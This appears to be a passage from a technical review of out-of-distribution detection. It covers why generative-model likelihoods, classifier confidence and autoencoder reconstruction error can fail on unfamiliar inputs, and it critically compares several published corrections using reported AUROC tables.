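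If likelihood mostly follows simplicity, larger departures should be harder to detect when they make the input simpler and easier to detect when they make it more complex. Recordings of brain activity show the same pattern. *OOD Detection for EEG-based Machine Learning in High-Risk Environments* (2026) reports that completely flat segments, which contain no signal, had the highest likelihoods, while artefacts with a large amplitude had very low ones. A detector that flags low likelihoods would therefore catch the large artefacts but miss the flat segments.

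### Why tables of data rarely show the effect

Most of these results come from images, and likelihood does not fail on every kind of data. Kim, Phee and Yoon (2026), in *Why Does Counterintuitive Likelihood Behavior Rarely Emerge in Tabular Anomaly Detection?*, trained flows on 47 tabular datasets, where each row is a case and each column a measured feature. They trained on half of the normal rows and tested on the other half plus all the anomalous rows. Likelihood had a mean AUROC of 0.86, higher than any of 13 other detectors. It did worse than guessing on only one dataset, yeast, where its AUROC was 0.47 and eight of the other detectors also scored below 0.5.

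Kim and colleagues count a failure as counterintuitive only if most other detectors beat the flow and each of them does so by more than a chosen margin. No table met this definition. In their main analysis none could have, because the margins were 0.3 or more and no detector beat the flow by more than 0.17 on any table. But the conclusion held for margins down to 0.002, and the count of one inversion in 47 doesn't depend on the definition. One reservation is that they chose each detector's settings, including the flow's, to maximise that detector's average AUROC on these same tables, which a designer without labelled anomalies could not do.

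Part of their explanation is that tables have fewer dimensions. Most have under 100 features, while a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values. When features are independent, their entropies add up, so small differences in each feature produce a large total difference, while the random variation in log-likelihood grows only with the square root of the number of features. In the Gaussian example, foreign data with $s=0.9$ give an AUROC of about 0.32 in 20 dimensions and practically zero in 3,072.

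Kim and colleagues checked the prediction by reducing images to a smaller number of roughly independent components before training a flow on them.

| Trained on / tested against | AUROC, 1,024 components | AUROC, 30 components |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 / SVHN | 0.23 | 0.31 |
| CIFAR-100 / SVHN | 0.08 | 0.35 |
| CelebA / SVHN | 0.12 | 0.47 |
| SVHN / CIFAR-100 | 0.99 | 0.86 |

With fewer components, both the inversion and the success in the opposite direction shrank. But the AUROC against SVHN stayed below 0.5 in all three cases, so having few dimensions makes an inversion milder without preventing it. The tables must also differ from images in some other way. One likely difference is that the anomalies come from the same table as the normal rows, and there is no particular reason to expect them to be simpler.

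Kim and colleagues point instead to weaker correlations between features. They measure these indirectly, by dividing a dataset's estimated intrinsic dimension by its number of features, so strongly correlated features give a low ratio. The ratio is at most 0.02 for the four image datasets they list and between 0.39 and 0.81 for the four tables they list. This agrees with the work on neighbouring pixels, since a table's columns have no neighbours that would let a flow predict them as easily as it predicts pixels. The evidence within the tables is weaker. Among the 28 tables where the flow ranked third or lower, 82% had a ratio below 0.5, but that figure means little without the same percentage for the 19 tables where it ranked first or second.

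## Can likelihood scores be corrected?

Several corrections raise the AUROC of a CIFAR-10 model against SVHN from below 0.1 to about 0.8 or more. They keep the trained generative model and combine its likelihood with something else, such as its expected value, a second model or the size of the compressed image. Most of them improve detection much less when the foreign images are closer to the training set, and some do badly on dataset pairs that plain likelihood handles well.

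### Flagging likelihoods that are too high

If foreign images have unusually high likelihoods, a detector can flag high values as well as low ones. Nalisnick and colleagues built their typicality test on this idea. For a batch of $M$ inputs, the score is

$$\hat\epsilon=\left|\,-\frac1M\sum_{m=1}^{M}\log p(x_m)-\hat H\,\right|$$

where $\hat H$ is the average of $-\log p$ over the training images, an estimate of the model's entropy. To set the threshold, they draw many random batches of the same size from held-out images of the training source and take the 99th percentile of the scores. About 1% of ordinary batches then cause a false alarm.

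With Glow trained on CIFAR-10, the two-sided test flagged 42% of SVHN batches of two images and every batch of ten. With Glow trained on ImageNet, it flagged 78% of SVHN batches of two but only 2% of CIFAR-10 batches. With 25 images per batch, it flagged 100% of SVHN batches and 74% of CIFAR-10 batches. Plain likelihood ranks these two datasets in the wrong order because SVHN's likelihoods are further above ImageNet's than CIFAR-10's are. A two-sided test counts deviations in either direction, so this larger deviation makes SVHN easier to detect than CIFAR-10.

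Testing inputs in batches helps because averaging reduces noise. The variance of an average over $M$ independent inputs is $1/M$ of the variance for one input. Bhumika K, Vidhya S and Krishnan (2026), in *A Probabilistic Circuit-Induced Pseudo-Metric for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, also use this fact to set the threshold of a batch test. Suppose foreign log-likelihoods follow a bell curve with the same spread as the training log-likelihoods and a mean one standard deviation higher. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, a two-sided test catches about 6% of single foreign inputs, 72% of batches of ten and 99% of batches of 25. These batch figures assume that every input in the batch is foreign. One foreign input among 24 ordinary ones shifts the average only a twenty-fifth as much as a fully foreign batch would.

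Larger batches don't help the test detect a dataset whose average likelihood matches that of the training data. Glow trained on CelebA gave CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 images nearly the same likelihoods as faces. Both CIFAR datasets scored even lower on the test than new CelebA images did, so no threshold could have separated them. The test did only a little better with Glow trained on CIFAR-10, flagging about 20% of CIFAR-100 batches of 150 images.

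Many applications need a decision about each image. Kim and Yoon (2026), in *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection*, tested several corrected scores on single images, using Glow and a second flow called ResFlow. The table gives AUROCs for models trained on CIFAR-10. Measured by likelihood, CelebA's faces are much nearer to CIFAR-10 than the house numbers are.

| Score | SVHN, ResFlow | SVHN, Glow | CelebA, ResFlow | CelebA, Glow |
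|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain likelihood | 0.03 | 0.08 | 0.63 | 0.51 |
| Typicality of the likelihood | 0.89 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.43 |
| Typicality of $z$ | 0.93 | 0.65 | 0.38 | 0.63 |
| Likelihood ratio | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.73 |
| Complexity correction | 0.79 | 0.87 | 0.63 | 0.56 |

The second kind of typicality score measures how far the flow's output $z$ lies from the thin shell where most samples from a standard normal distribution fall. On SVHN, both typicality scores work well with ResFlow but much less well with Glow. On CelebA, three of the four results are below 0.5. A two-sided score tends to rate foreign images as more typical than training images when the foreign images' likelihoods cluster more tightly around the training average than the training images' likelihoods do.

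### Subtracting what all images have in common

Much of an image's likelihood comes from regularities that almost all images share, such as neighbouring pixels of similar colour. In 2019 Ren and colleagues proposed cancelling this part with a second generative model, the background model, trained on corrupted copies of the training images. The anomaly score is

$$S(x)=\log p_b(x)-\log p(x)$$

where $p_b$ is the background density. In Kim and Yoon's version, the corruption changes each pixel with a probability of 0.2. It damages the content that distinguishes the training set, so ideally the two models differ only in their knowledge of that content.

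Serrà and colleagues replaced the second model with an ordinary image compressor. If $L(x)$ is the length of the compressed file in bits, their score is

$$S(x)=-\log_2 p(x)-L(x)$$

One correction subtracts the length of an image's compressed file from its negative log-likelihood. A plain image has a high likelihood but also a short file, so the correction subtracts less, which offsets the image's advantage. Because a file's length corresponds to a negative log-probability, the corrected score is also a likelihood ratio, with the distribution implied by the compressor as the background model.

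In Kim and Yoon's experiments, both scores reverse the SVHN inversion and detect SVHN usefully. But the likelihood ratio is very sensitive to its implementation. Kamkari and colleagues ran it on their own flow and measured 0.299 on SVHN, still an inversion, and 0.396 on CelebA. Their complexity correction reached 0.835 on SVHN but only 0.479 on CelebA.

### Adding the local dimension

Kamkari and colleagues combine likelihood with the local intrinsic dimension, which is lower for simple images. Their detector accepts an image only if its likelihood and its dimension are both high enough:

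$$\text{flag } x \text{ if } \log p(x)<\psi_1 \text{ or } \mathrm{LID}(x)<\psi_2$$

For a flow, they estimate the dimension from how the image changes when $z$ changes slightly. The derivatives of the image with respect to $z$ form a matrix with one singular value per direction, which measures the stretching in that direction. The estimate is the number of singular values above a cutoff. They choose the cutoff so that the estimates for training images agree with those of a standard method based on each image's nearest neighbours.

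With a flow trained on CIFAR-10, the AUROC rose from 0.063 to 0.936 on SVHN and from 0.391 to 0.655 on CelebA. These figures are optimistic. The method uses two thresholds, so many pairs of thresholds can give the same false-alarm rate, and Kamkari and colleagues count the best pair at each rate, which no one could identify without foreign data. The method also can't score below plain likelihood when measured this way, because setting $\psi_2$ to zero reduces it to plain likelihood.

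### Adding noise to unfamiliar images

Simple foreign data score too high because their entropy is low, so Kim and Yoon first raised the entropy of the SVHN images by adding Gaussian noise only to those images. Once the noise's standard deviation passed about 0.01, the AUROC was close to 1 for Glow models trained on CIFAR-10 and on CelebA.

They also prove a lower bound on the margin by which training data outscore noisy foreign data on average. With noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ in $D$ dimensions, the margin is at least

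$$\frac D2\ln\!\left(e^{2H(Q)/D}+2\pi e\,\sigma^2\right)-H(P)-\mathrm{KL}(P,M)$$

where $P$ is the training distribution, $Q$ the foreign one and $M$ the model. The first term is a lower bound on the entropy of the noisy foreign data and grows with $\sigma$. The bound leaves out the KL divergence of the noisy foreign data from the model, which can only increase the margin. For a perfect model of a standard normal distribution and foreign data with half the spread, the bound becomes positive when $\sigma$ exceeds 0.87, the point at which the noisy foreign data are as spread out as the training data. Real images need far less noise, presumably because they vary so little in most directions.

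In use, nobody knows which images are foreign. Kim and Yoon's method, called SPEM (semantic proportional entropy manipulation), therefore bases the amount of noise on similarity to the training images:

1. Train a flow on the training images.
2. Run every training image through a ResNet-152, a classifier already trained on ImageNet, and store its features, cutting off unusually large values.
3. For a test image, compute the cosine similarity between its features and each stored set, and keep the highest value, $\lambda$.
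4. Add Gaussian noise with standard deviation $(1-\lambda)\alpha$ to every pixel value, with $\alpha$ set to 0.4.
5. Score the noisy image by its likelihood under the flow, and flag it if the likelihood is low.

An image with a similarity of 0.95 gets noise of 0.02, and one with a similarity of 0.70 gets noise of 0.12. Kim and Yoon also tested a variant that discards the image after step 3 and gives the flow only noise, with $\alpha$ set to 0.1. The table shows AUROCs with ResFlow on all ten dataset pairs.

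| Trained on / tested against | Likelihood | SPEM | Noise only | Similarity alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 / SVHN | 0.0256 | 0.9915 | 0.9942 | 0.9954 |
| CIFAR-100 / SVHN | 0.0277 | 0.9359 | 0.9460 | 0.9530 |
| CelebA / SVHN | 0.0163 | 1.0000 | 1.0000 | 1.0000 |
| CIFAR-10 / CelebA | 0.6346 | 0.9830 | 0.9876 | 0.9894 |
| FashionMNIST / MNIST | 0.8797 | 0.9206 | 0.9440 | 0.9445 |
| SVHN / CIFAR-10 | 0.9967 | 0.9997 | 0.9997 | 0.9998 |
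| SVHN / CIFAR-100 | 0.9950 | 0.9993 | 0.9989 | 0.9990 |
| SVHN / CelebA | 0.9988 | 1.0000 | 1.0000 | 1.0000 |
| CelebA / CIFAR-10 | 0.5819 | 0.9999 | 0.9999 | 0.9999 |
| MNIST / FashionMNIST | 0.9786 | 1.0000 | 1.0000 | 1.0000 |

SPEM improves on plain likelihood on all ten pairs, but similarity alone does at least as well as SPEM on nine of them. The exception is SVHN against CIFAR-100, where SPEM is ahead by 0.0003. So nearly all the detection comes from the ResNet's features. Kim and Yoon say they do not claim to surpass similarity alone, and that the fair test of their theory is a comparison with plain likelihood on the same flow.

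They take the success of pure noise as evidence that a flow's likelihood follows entropy rather than content. That success also suggests that the flow adds almost nothing. Stronger noise has a lower likelihood, so the flow's score mostly reflects the noise level, which depends only on $\lambda$. An image has 3,072 independent noise values, enough to estimate their standard deviation to within about 1.3%, so $\lambda$ can be recovered almost exactly from the score, but the score can't contain any further information about the image. In the table, the noise-only variant never does better than similarity alone.

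To show that the flow can contribute, Kim and Yoon replaced the real similarities with random numbers that were only slightly higher for training images. These numbers alone gave an AUROC of 0.76. When SPEM used them to set the noise for a ResFlow trained on SVHN, the AUROC rose to 0.82 against CIFAR-10 and 0.78 against CelebA, so the flow did contribute. But the flow's likelihood without added noise has an AUROC above 0.99 on both pairs, which means that the unreliable similarity measure made a good detector much worse.

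Another test used handwritten digits with 15 kinds of corruption. SPEM scored slightly higher than similarity on corruptions that change the entropy, such as altered brightness (0.992 against 0.983), and slightly lower when the digits were rescaled (0.768 against 0.788). None of the ten main pairs is as close as CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, so it is unclear how well SPEM handles a near shift between photographs.

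### Detectors based on diffusion models

Diffusion models offer other scores besides likelihood, because they learn to remove noise from images. The simplest adds noise to an image, lets the model restore it and measures the error. One would expect larger errors on foreign images. Javid, Shoushtari and González-Prelcic (2026), in *DUO*, show when this expectation fails. Write $D_P$ for the best possible denoiser for the training source and $D_Q$ for the best one for the foreign source. At a given noise level, the average error of $D_P$ on foreign images exceeds its average error on training images by

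$$V_Q-V_P+\mathbb{E}_Q\lVert D_P-D_Q\rVert^2$$

Here $V_P$ and $V_Q$ are the errors that remain when each source has its own best denoiser. The last term is never negative and grows as the two denoisers disagree more. But if the foreign images are much easier to denoise, $V_Q-V_P$ is negative and can outweigh the last term. The formula has the same structure as the entropy formula for likelihood, with ease of denoising in place of low entropy.

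For example, suppose every training value is −1 or 1 and every foreign value is 0. Under heavy noise, the denoiser can't distinguish −1 from 1, so it predicts something close to 0 for every input. Its error is then close to 0 on foreign inputs and about 1 on training inputs. Javid and colleagues prove a similar result for training data on two parallel sheets and foreign data halfway between them. With less noise, the error is larger on foreign inputs, as usual.

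Shoushtari, Wang and colleagues (2025) argued in *EigenScore* that expected denoising error is larger on foreign inputs. The inequality they rely on compares two denoisers on the same foreign images. It implies that $D_P$ does worse on these images than $D_Q$ would, but it does not show whether $D_P$ does worse on them than on training images.

Their detector instead uses the uncertainty that remains about the clean image given the noisy one. They estimate it by nudging the noisy image in various directions, measuring how far the restored image moves each time, and adding up the largest few movements. In the example with −1 and 1, a noisy version of 0 is as ambiguous as possible, so this score is high where the restoration error is low. DUO takes a similar measurement in the network's intermediate layers, uses training-source images to put it on the same scale as the restoration error, and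 averages the two.

Javid and colleagues compared 13 detectors on the 12 ordered pairs of CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, SVHN and CelebA. The table shows four of the detectors, of which only DDPM-OOD uses restoration error. CIFAR-100 is the near shift for CIFAR-10, and vice versa.

| Trained on / tested against | Likelihood | DDPM-OOD | EigenScore | DUO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 / CIFAR-100 (near) | 0.558 | 0.618 | 0.880 | 0.876 |
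| CIFAR-10 / SVHN | 0.545 | 0.944 | 0.810 | 0.986 |
| CIFAR-10 / CelebA | 0.599 | 0.642 | 0.873 | 0.872 |
| CIFAR-100 / CIFAR-10 (near) | 0.480 | 0.462 | 0.642 | 0.657 |
| CIFAR-100 / SVHN | 0.481 | 0.870 | 0.661 | 0.839 |
| CIFAR-100 / CelebA | 0.484 | 0.496 | 0.427 | 0.544 |
| Average of all 12 pairs | 0.584 | 0.817 | 0.838 | 0.897 |

EigenScore can detect a larger departure less well than a smaller one, going by benchmark labels. When trained on CIFAR-10, it detects CIFAR-100 better than SVHN, though almost anyone would call SVHN the larger departure. DUO corrects this and has the best average. It also runs the network only 197 times per image, compared with 7,000 for EigenScore. But when trained on CIFAR-100, DUO still detects CIFAR-10 better than faces, on which it barely beats guessing.

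The figures come from a single set of implementations, in which plain diffusion likelihood has an AUROC of 0.545 on CIFAR-10 against SVHN. Kamkari and colleagues measured 0.064 for the same datasets, so comparing numbers across papers is risky.

### A perfect density and the choice of coordinates

All these corrections leave open whether density is the right thing to measure. Le Lan and Dinh argue in *Perfect density models cannot guarantee anomaly detection* that it isn't. Recording the same data in different coordinates, such as by storing each number's square instead of the number itself, changes which inputs have high density, but it shouldn't change which ones count as anomalous.

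In one dimension the effect has no limits. If an increasing function $f$ converts the old coordinate to the new one, the density at $f(x)$ is $p(x)/f'(x)$. Now take any positive score $s(x)$ whatsoever and choose $f$ so that

$$f'(x)=\frac{p(x)}{s(x)}$$

The density in the new coordinate is then exactly $s(x)$, so the detector can fail even with a perfect density model. If $s$ is constant, every input has the same density and the detector does no better than chance. If $s$ is highest on foreign inputs, the detector ranks them as more typical than familiar ones.

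Kamkari and colleagues reply that detection would be ill-posed if familiar and foreign images overlapped. If they don't overlap, every foreign image has a true density of zero in any coordinates, so a perfect model would detect them all. This answers Le Lan and Dinh's objection for perfect models. But a trained flow gives every image some density, and whether that density is higher or lower than a training image's still depends on the coordinates.

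Järve, Haavel and Kull (2025), in *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, accept that density depends on the coordinates and ask when it detects foreign data well. They prove that it gives the highest possible AUROC if the foreign data are uniform. The best detector ranks inputs by $q(x)/p(x)$, which is the same as ranking them by low $p$ when $q$ is constant. They suspect that some change of coordinates can always make the foreign data uniform, but leave this to future work. In one dimension, the change that makes $q$ uniform turns the density $p$ into a multiple of $p/q$, so finding it takes the same knowledge of $q$ as computing the likelihood ratio. The ratio is the same in all coordinates, because a change of coordinates $f$ divides both densities by $f'(x)$, which cancels.

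They also tested whether a classifier's features are better coordinates than pixels by training a diffusion model on ResNet-18 features. With CIFAR-10 as the training set, the model's likelihood had an AUROC of 0.933 on SVHN and 0.865 on CIFAR-100, so the inversion was gone. On ImageNet-200, a set of 200 ImageNet classes, its AUROC was only 0.52 on near shifts and 0.64 on far ones, while a nearest-neighbour detector using the same features reached 0.82 and 0.93. A Gaussian fitted to the features also did better than the diffusion model, so the poor result may be due to the model's training rather than the features.

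### When the foreign images are not simpler

Without knowledge of $q$, a correction has to rely on a guess about it. The complexity correction works if foreign images are simpler than the training images. That guess is wrong when a model is trained on SVHN and tested on CIFAR-10. The CIFAR-10 photographs have low likelihoods, which would identify them as foreign, but they also compress to long files, and subtracting the file length removes much of the difference. The likelihood ratio also depends on a guess, since the background model stands in for the foreign source. The table shows AUROCs for training on SVHN and testing on CIFAR-10, from Kim and Yoon's two flows and from Kamkari and colleagues' flow.

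| Score, trained on SVHN / tested against CIFAR-10 | ResFlow | Glow | Kamkari and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain likelihood | 0.997 | 0.992 | 0.987 |
| Complexity correction | 0.991 | 0.527 | 0.771 |
| Likelihood ratio | 0.964 | 0.108 | 0.302 |
| Typicality of the likelihood | 0.994 | 0.989 | – |
| Likelihood and dimension | – | – | 0.987 |
| SPEM | 1.000 | 0.999 | – |

On two of the three flows, the likelihood ratio caused an inversion where plain likelihood was almost perfect. Both corrections also did badly with ResFlow on another pair of this kind, with MNIST digits as the training set and clothing images as the foreign set. Plain likelihood had an AUROC of 0.979, compared with 0.341 for the complexity correction and 0.087 for the likelihood ratio.

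The typicality test can work whether foreign likelihoods are high or low, as long as they are unusual. Combining likelihood with dimension assumes that any foreign images with high likelihoods have a low dimension. SPEM relies on the ResNet's features to separate familiar from foreign images. It doesn't require a guess about which source is simpler, although Kim and Yoon suggest adjusting $\alpha$ if one is available.

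Kamkari and colleagues say that researchers often leave out comparisons that plain likelihood already handles well, such as detecting CIFAR-10 images with a model trained on SVHN. They suggest that the two subtraction methods have in effect been overfitted to the cases where likelihood is known to fail.

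## Why can classifiers and autoencoders fail on the inputs farthest from their data?

Instead of a generative model's likelihood, a detector can use the confidence that every classifier computes along with its answer. Designers often treat low confidence as a sign of unfamiliar data. A detector can also use the errors of an autoencoder, a network that compresses its inputs and then restores them. These errors are usually larger on unfamiliar inputs. Both the low confidence and the large errors can disappear far from the training data, because many neural networks become linear there.

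### Confidence as a detector

A classifier first computes a raw score for each class, called a logit. The softmax function then converts the logits $f_1(x),\dots,f_K(x)$ into probabilities:

$$p_k(x)=\frac{e^{f_k(x)}}{\sum_{r=1}^{K}e^{f_r(x)}}$$

The confidence is the largest of these probabilities, and the detector flags inputs with low confidence. Confidence depends only on the differences between logits. With two classes and a gap of $g$ between the higher and the lower logit, it is $1/(1+e^{-g})$, which is 0.5 when the gap is zero and approaches 1 as the gap grows.

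Most classifiers contain units called ReLUs, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. As long as the same units stay active, each layer multiplies by a fixed matrix and adds a constant, so the whole network has the form $f(x)=Vx+a$. The inputs that share a pattern of active units form a convex region with flat sides, and a network has finitely many of these regions.

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, worked out what this implies for confidence. They take an input $x$ and multiply it by an ever larger factor $\alpha$, so that it moves away from the origin along a ray:

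1. A ray that leaves a region can't return to it, because a convex region contains the whole line between any two of its points.
2. Since the number of regions is finite, the ray eventually enters a last region and stays there.
3. In that region, the gap between the logits of classes $k$ and $l$ is $\alpha(v_k-v_l)\cdot x+(a_k-a_l)$, where $v_k$ is the row of $V$ for class $k$.
4. The class with the largest $v_k\cdot x$ therefore leads every other class by a gap that grows in proportion to distance, and its probability tends to 1.

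For example, suppose a network has one input $x$ and one ReLU, $h=\max(0,x)$, and all its training inputs lie between 0 and 2. Class A has the logit $2h-1$ and class B has the logit 0, so for positive $x$ the gap between the logits is $2x-1$.

| $x$ | Logit gap | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.73 |
| 2 | 3 | 0.953 |
| 3 | 5 | 0.993 |
| 10 | 19 | 0.99999999 |

Confidence is lowest in the middle of the training range, and every input beyond 2 has higher confidence than any training input. Any threshold for low confidence that flags the input at 10 therefore also flags all the training data.

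The theorem assumes that no region's matrix $V$ has two identical rows. The small network breaks this condition for negative $x$, where the ReLU outputs zero and neither logit changes, so its confidence in class B stays at 0.73 however far the input moves. Hein and colleagues find it hard to imagine a normally trained network that breaks the condition, unless its output is constant. The theorem also holds only for almost every direction, because two classes can tie for the steepest slope, as they do along some decision boundaries.

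The theorem covers convolutional and residual networks as well as simple ones. Temperature scaling, which divides all logits by a constant, is a common way to reduce overconfidence, but it doesn't prevent the effect. Dividing by 10 lowers the confidence at $x=10$ to 0.87, but the confidence at $x=100$ is still almost exactly 1. With two classes, the division also preserves the ranking of inputs by confidence, so AUROC stays the same.

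### Images have a limited range

Pixel values run from 0 to 1, so images can't be scaled up without limit, and the theorem doesn't apply directly to them. Hein and colleagues multiplied random noise images by increasing factors to find the factor needed for a classifier to reach 99.9% confidence. They also clipped the scaled images to the valid range and measured how many still had a confidence above 95%.

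| Classifier trained on | Median factor needed | Above 95% confidence after clipping |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.5 | 98.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8.1 | 99.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | 9.9 | 99.8% |
| SVHN | 28.1 | 99.9% |

At a factor of 8.1, clipping sets about 88% of the colour values to their maximum, which leaves an almost white image with scattered dark or coloured specks. A classifier can therefore assign very high confidence to valid images with no recognisable content.

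The failure is milder on ordinary images from other datasets. For the MNIST classifier, confidence had an AUROC of 0.883 on handwritten letters, 0.972 on clothing and 0.996 on grey photographs, so detection improved as the images became less like digits. For the CIFAR-10 classifier, the AUROC was 0.856 on CIFAR-100, 0.850 on SVHN and 0.827 on blurred noise. By benchmark labels, detection there got slightly worse with distance, but it stayed well above 0.5, the level of chance.

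### Multiplying one measurement

Measurements in a table often have no built-in limit, and a wrong unit or a faulty device can multiply a value by a thousand. Ulmer, Meijerink and Cinà (2020), in *Trust Issues*, simulated such errors in intensive-care records. Their classifiers used 588 features from a patient's first 48 hours to predict death in hospital. They picked one feature at random, multiplied it by 10, 100, 1,000 or 10,000 throughout the test set, and measured how well the classifiers' uncertainty separated the altered records from the originals. They repeated this for 100 features.

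For most classifiers, AUROC fell as the factor rose and ended far below 0.5. Only the size of one change varied, so this is a clear reversal as well as an inversion. Averaging several networks or using other measures of uncertainty mostly didn't help.

Two kinds of classifier were exceptions. One was a Bayesian network that predicted deaths poorly. Its AUROC was about 0.63 on one database, compared with 0.85 for an ordinary network, and Ulmer and colleagues suspect that its uncertainty came from this poor fit. The other was an anchored ensemble, a group of networks that are each pulled towards a different random set of weights during training. This makes their predictions more likely to differ far from the data.

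In *Know Your Limits*, Ulmer and Cinà (2020) extend the theorem of Hein and colleagues to inputs in which a single feature grows. This requires that, in the last region, the feature affects every logit, each by a different amount. They also prove, under a similar condition, that several uncertainty measures for groups of networks converge to fixed values.

However, uncertainty can settle at a high value. If two networks become certain of different classes, their average prediction is 0.5 for each class, which is as uncertain as possible. The result shows that uncertainty stops changing with distance, but detection depends on the value it settles at. This is consistent with the success of the anchored ensemble.

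*Unmasking the Chameleons* repeated the scaling test on newer records with 17 detectors attached to three kinds of classifier. Plain and residual networks were again overconfident on strongly scaled inputs, while detection with a transformer improved as the scaling factor grew. The difference also appeared without artificial scaling, when the classifiers were trained on records from one hospital and tested on patients from a database covering many hospitals. Some detectors did worse than guessing on the plain and residual networks, but all of them beat guessing on the transformer.

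The benchmark credits the transformer's attention mechanism, which relates features to one another. Another possible explanation is layer normalization, a standard part of transformers that rescales a layer's values to a fixed size. Rashid, Hacker and colleagues (2024) point out in *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* that logits computed after this step can't grow without limit. But they can still be large, and a maximum gap of 10 between two classes' logits allows a confidence of 0.99995.

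Small shifts were also hard to detect. In experiments by Ulmer and colleagues, almost no method recognised patient groups that were missing from training, such as emergency admissions. The exception was newborns, who differed from the training patients in more features than any other group.

### Reconstruction error

An autoencoder has an encoder, which turns the input into a short code, and a decoder, which reconstructs the input from that code. Training minimises the squared difference between each training input and its reconstruction. Because the code is short, the network has to rely on regularities in the training data, so inputs without those regularities should have a large reconstruction error.

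A linear example shows how an autoencoder can fail on inputs far from its data. Suppose the training points lie on the diagonal between (0, 0) and (1, 1). An autoencoder with a single number as its code can reconstruct them perfectly by storing the average of the two coordinates and outputting it twice.

- The point (1, 0) has the code 0.5 and comes back as (0.5, 0.5), with a squared error of 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5.
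- The point (100, 100) has the code 100 and comes back unchanged, with an error of zero.

The detector can flag (1, 0), which is about 0.7 from the nearest training point, but not (100, 100), which is 140 away.

*Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection Are Unreliable* (Bouman and Heskes, 2025) proves that linear autoencoders can perfectly reconstruct inputs arbitrarily far from their training data. A fully trained linear autoencoder with $d$ numbers in its code projects every input onto the $d$-dimensional plane that best fits the training data. Any input already on that plane is therefore reconstructed without error, however far it is from the data.

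Most distant points are not on the plane, though. In the example, $(t,0)$ has a squared error of $t^2/2$, so detection in that direction gets easier with distance. This helps explain why an autoencoder passed the scaling test on hospital records. It compressed 588 features into a code of 15 numbers. If it had been linear, on average only 15/588, or 2.6%, of the squared change from multiplying one feature would have fallen within the plane, and the rest would have appeared as error. The autoencoder in *Unmasking the Chameleons* also detected larger departures more easily. After training on one hospital's older patients, it had an AUROC of only 0.57 on the younger ones. When trained on the whole database, it reached 0.998 on patients from the other database.

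Real autoencoders are usually not linear, but those with ReLUs become linear in their outer regions for the same reason that classifiers do. Bouman and Heskes trained small ones on sets of points in two dimensions. With a single cluster of training points, the reconstruction was almost perfect in an area well outside the cluster, and better there than in much of the area the cluster covered. The encoder and decoder don't always match exactly in such areas, so the error may rise again farther out.

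Sigmoid units, whose output levels off for large inputs, avoided this problem when the training data formed one cluster. But with two clusters, the sigmoid autoencoder had unexpectedly low errors in a band between them, a failure caused by the gap in the training data rather than by distance from it.

Bouman and Heskes trained an autoencoder with a two-number code on images of the handwritten digits 4, 5 and 7. They decoded a grid of codes into images, then ran those images through the autoencoder again. The reconstruction error mostly grew with distance from the codes of the training images, but at one outlying point it was only 0.014, compared with at least 8.47 for the training images. The image at that point shared some strokes with the digits but didn't resemble any of them. A similar search with the digits 0 and 1 found a blend of the two with an error of 0.022, compared with at least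 1.61 for training images, although its code lay between those of the 0s and the 1s.

These images are unusual because the decoder produced them. The autoencoder returns such an image unchanged whenever the encoder assigns it the code that produced it, which is much less likely to happen with an image from elsewhere. The search shows that badly missed inputs exist, but not how often a camera would record one. The failures depended on the choice of digits and the random starting weights, and some vanished after one round of training and reappeared after the next. Some low errors outside the training codes were desirable because they belonged to slanted handwritten 1s. Bouman and Heskes recommend searching for missed inputs before relying on an autoencoder, because its results on normal data can't reveal them.

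### Predictions can also drift towards a constant

Confidence often falls on very strange inputs, despite the theorem. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, found that predictions tend to move towards a constant as inputs become less like the training data. The constant is close to the best prediction one could make without seeing the input:

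$$f^*=\arg\min_{f}\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathcal L(f,y_i)$$

Here $\mathcal L$ is the training loss and $y_i$ are the training labels. For an ordinary classifier, the constant is the share of each class in the training data. With ten equally common classes, it gives each class a probability of 0.1, so the classifier becomes less confident as its output drifts towards the constant.

Kang and colleagues tested this on eight training datasets of images and text. To measure the size of a shift, they trained a simple classifier to tell the new data from the training data, and used the average probability it gave to the correct source. In nearly all their comparisons, the tested models' predictions were closer to the constant when the shift was larger. The comparisons included blurred faces, sketches of familiar objects and product reviews by new users.

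They attribute this to shrinking features inside the network. Training aligns each layer's weights with a small set of directions in which the features of training inputs lie. The features of unfamiliar inputs fit these directions less well, so multiplying them by the weights gives smaller values. This shrinkage builds up over the layers until fixed constants, such as bias terms, determine most of the output. In their experiments, these constants alone produced nearly the same output as $f^*$.

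They also found exceptions. When they altered images of digits to mislead a classifier, the features became larger and the predictions moved away from the constant. The same happened with a model that predicts age from photographs of faces when they added speckled noise to the photographs. The predicted ages rose with the noise, and the researchers suspect that the model treats uneven texture as wrinkles. Blurring the same photographs moved the predictions toward the constant, as expected.

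### When confidence rises and when it falls

The two findings are compatible. Suppose the gap between two logits is $w\cdot h$, where $h$ contains the last layer's features and $w$ the difference between the two classes' weights. If $\theta$ is the angle between them, then

$$w\cdot h=\lVert w\rVert\,\lVert h\rVert\cos\theta$$

Strange content tends to reduce $\cos\theta$, both in this layer and in earlier ones, whereas larger input values increase $\lVert h\rVert$. Suppose a training image has a gap of 8, and a strange image with values of the same size fits the weights a sixteenth as well. The strange image then has a gap of 0.5 and a confidence of 0.62. If we multiply its values by 20 and the bias terms are negligible, its gap becomes 10 and its confidence 0.99995.

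The theory of Kang and colleagues covers only inputs with a length of at most 1, which excludes the distant inputs in the theorem of Hein and colleagues. It uses ReLU networks without bias terms, except for a final one in part of the analysis. Without bias terms, multiplying the input by $t$ also multiplies the gap by $t$. Kang and colleagues' model therefore also becomes highly confident at great distances if inputs can be large enough.

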